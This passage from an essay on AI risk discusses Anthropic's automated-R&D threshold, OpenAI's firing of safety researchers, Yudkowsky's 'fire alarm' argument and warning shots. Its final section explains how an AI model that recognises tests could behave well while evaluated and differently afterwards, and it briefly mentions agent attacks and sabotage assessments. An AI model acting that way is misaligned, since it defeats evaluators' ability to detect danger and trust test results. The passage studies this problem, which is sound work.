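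The exact figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in its amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

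### People who leave

Employees can warn the public when their company doesn't. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The AP also reported that the researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job.

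An outsider can't judge who is right without the records, but the dismissals may affect later warnings even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If other employees now think they could be fired for talking to an evaluator, they are more likely to stay silent about a danger.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed. He puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per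 cent but considers current models low-risk.

A resignation is good evidence that somebody is sincere, because it usually costs them a lot of money, but it is weaker evidence about the danger. Coxon and Hubinger both take extinction seriously and may disagree mainly about where a worried person can do the most good. In October, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. Those who leave can speak more freely, but they lose access to the evidence inside the companies, and the public would then depend on the less worried colleagues who stay.

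### Fire alarms

Some people say they will take the danger from AI seriously once there are clear signs of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no sign will be clear enough. He began with an experiment from the 1960s in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38 per cent of groups. If each had been as likely to act as a student alone, the figure would have been about 98 per cent. Students in groups stayed put because they saw the others sitting calmly.

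Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Its value as proof of a fire matters less. He expected AI to give plenty of ambiguous signs but none that would work like an alarm, since even the people closest to an invention can fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

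The events of 2026 partly support Yudkowsky. They persuaded Amodei, but not President Trump, that AI should slow down. They have changed the minds of some influential people without producing the general agreement that a fire alarm produces.

People can agree in advance on what will trigger a warning. The asteroid network's members had set the trigger at a 1 per cent chance of impact, so in January 2025 nobody had to believe that the asteroid would hit or decide whether a warning would look foolish. Anthropic's threshold is an attempt to do the same for AI. It has worked less well so far because the company that has to report crossing the threshold also holds and interprets the evidence. Regulators could set the threshold themselves and give an outside body the right to see the data.

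### Warning shots

Other people put their hopes in a "warning shot", an AI accident bad enough to make governments act but small enough to recover from. Accidents in other fields have sometimes had this effect. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

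The deaths at the leaded petrol plant in 1924 were also a warning shot, but they drew attention to the sudden poisoning of workers, which manufacturers could reduce with better precautions. The slow poisoning of everybody else continued for decades. An accident can lead people to fix the danger it revealed and feel safer about another danger it didn't reveal.

OpenAI's decision to train without internet access should make another attack by its agents less likely, but it does little about a model that behaves well throughout training and causes harm only after people have given it important work. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure may come too late to serve as a warning.

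The speed of AI progress is another difficulty. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol about two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, which is fast for a treaty. If METR's central estimate holds across the industry, AI now makes as much progress on well-specified tasks in two years as it used to make in four. By the time a warning about one generation of models leads to rules, a much stronger generation might have arrived.

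Hoping for a warning shot also means hoping that some people are harmed, seriously enough to prompt action but not catastrophically. Governments already have small accidents to learn from, including the Medicare breach.

### Systems that may recognise a test

An AI model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well in the test and differently afterwards. By contrast, an asteroid's orbit doesn't depend on whether astronomers are watching it, and leaded petrol gave off lead no matter who measured it.

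Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and passes every safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1.1 per cent. Now suppose half of all dangerous models recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The test still catches 90 per cent of the others, so 55 per cent of dangerous models pass, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 5.8 per cent. If every dangerous model does this, a pass leaves the chance at 10 per cent.

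More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, so a test may become less informative when people need it most. Repeating the test does not help much, because a model that recognised it once is likely to recognise it again.

METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, one of METR's concerns was that a model's awareness of being tested could weaken the assessment.

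Manufactured products offer a partial precedent. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had discovered this by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving. Developers can similarly monitor what AI models do in real use, which is how several of the 2026 incidents came to light.

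But people at Volkswagen knew what the software did because they had designed it that way, and investigators could question them and read their emails. If an AI model learned during training to behave well only when watched, its developers might not know, so questioning them or reading their emails would not reveal the problem. Monitoring real use would reveal it only after the model had started to cause harm. This is a strong reason to study the inner workings of models, where researchers may find signs of deception that are not visible in a model's behaviour.
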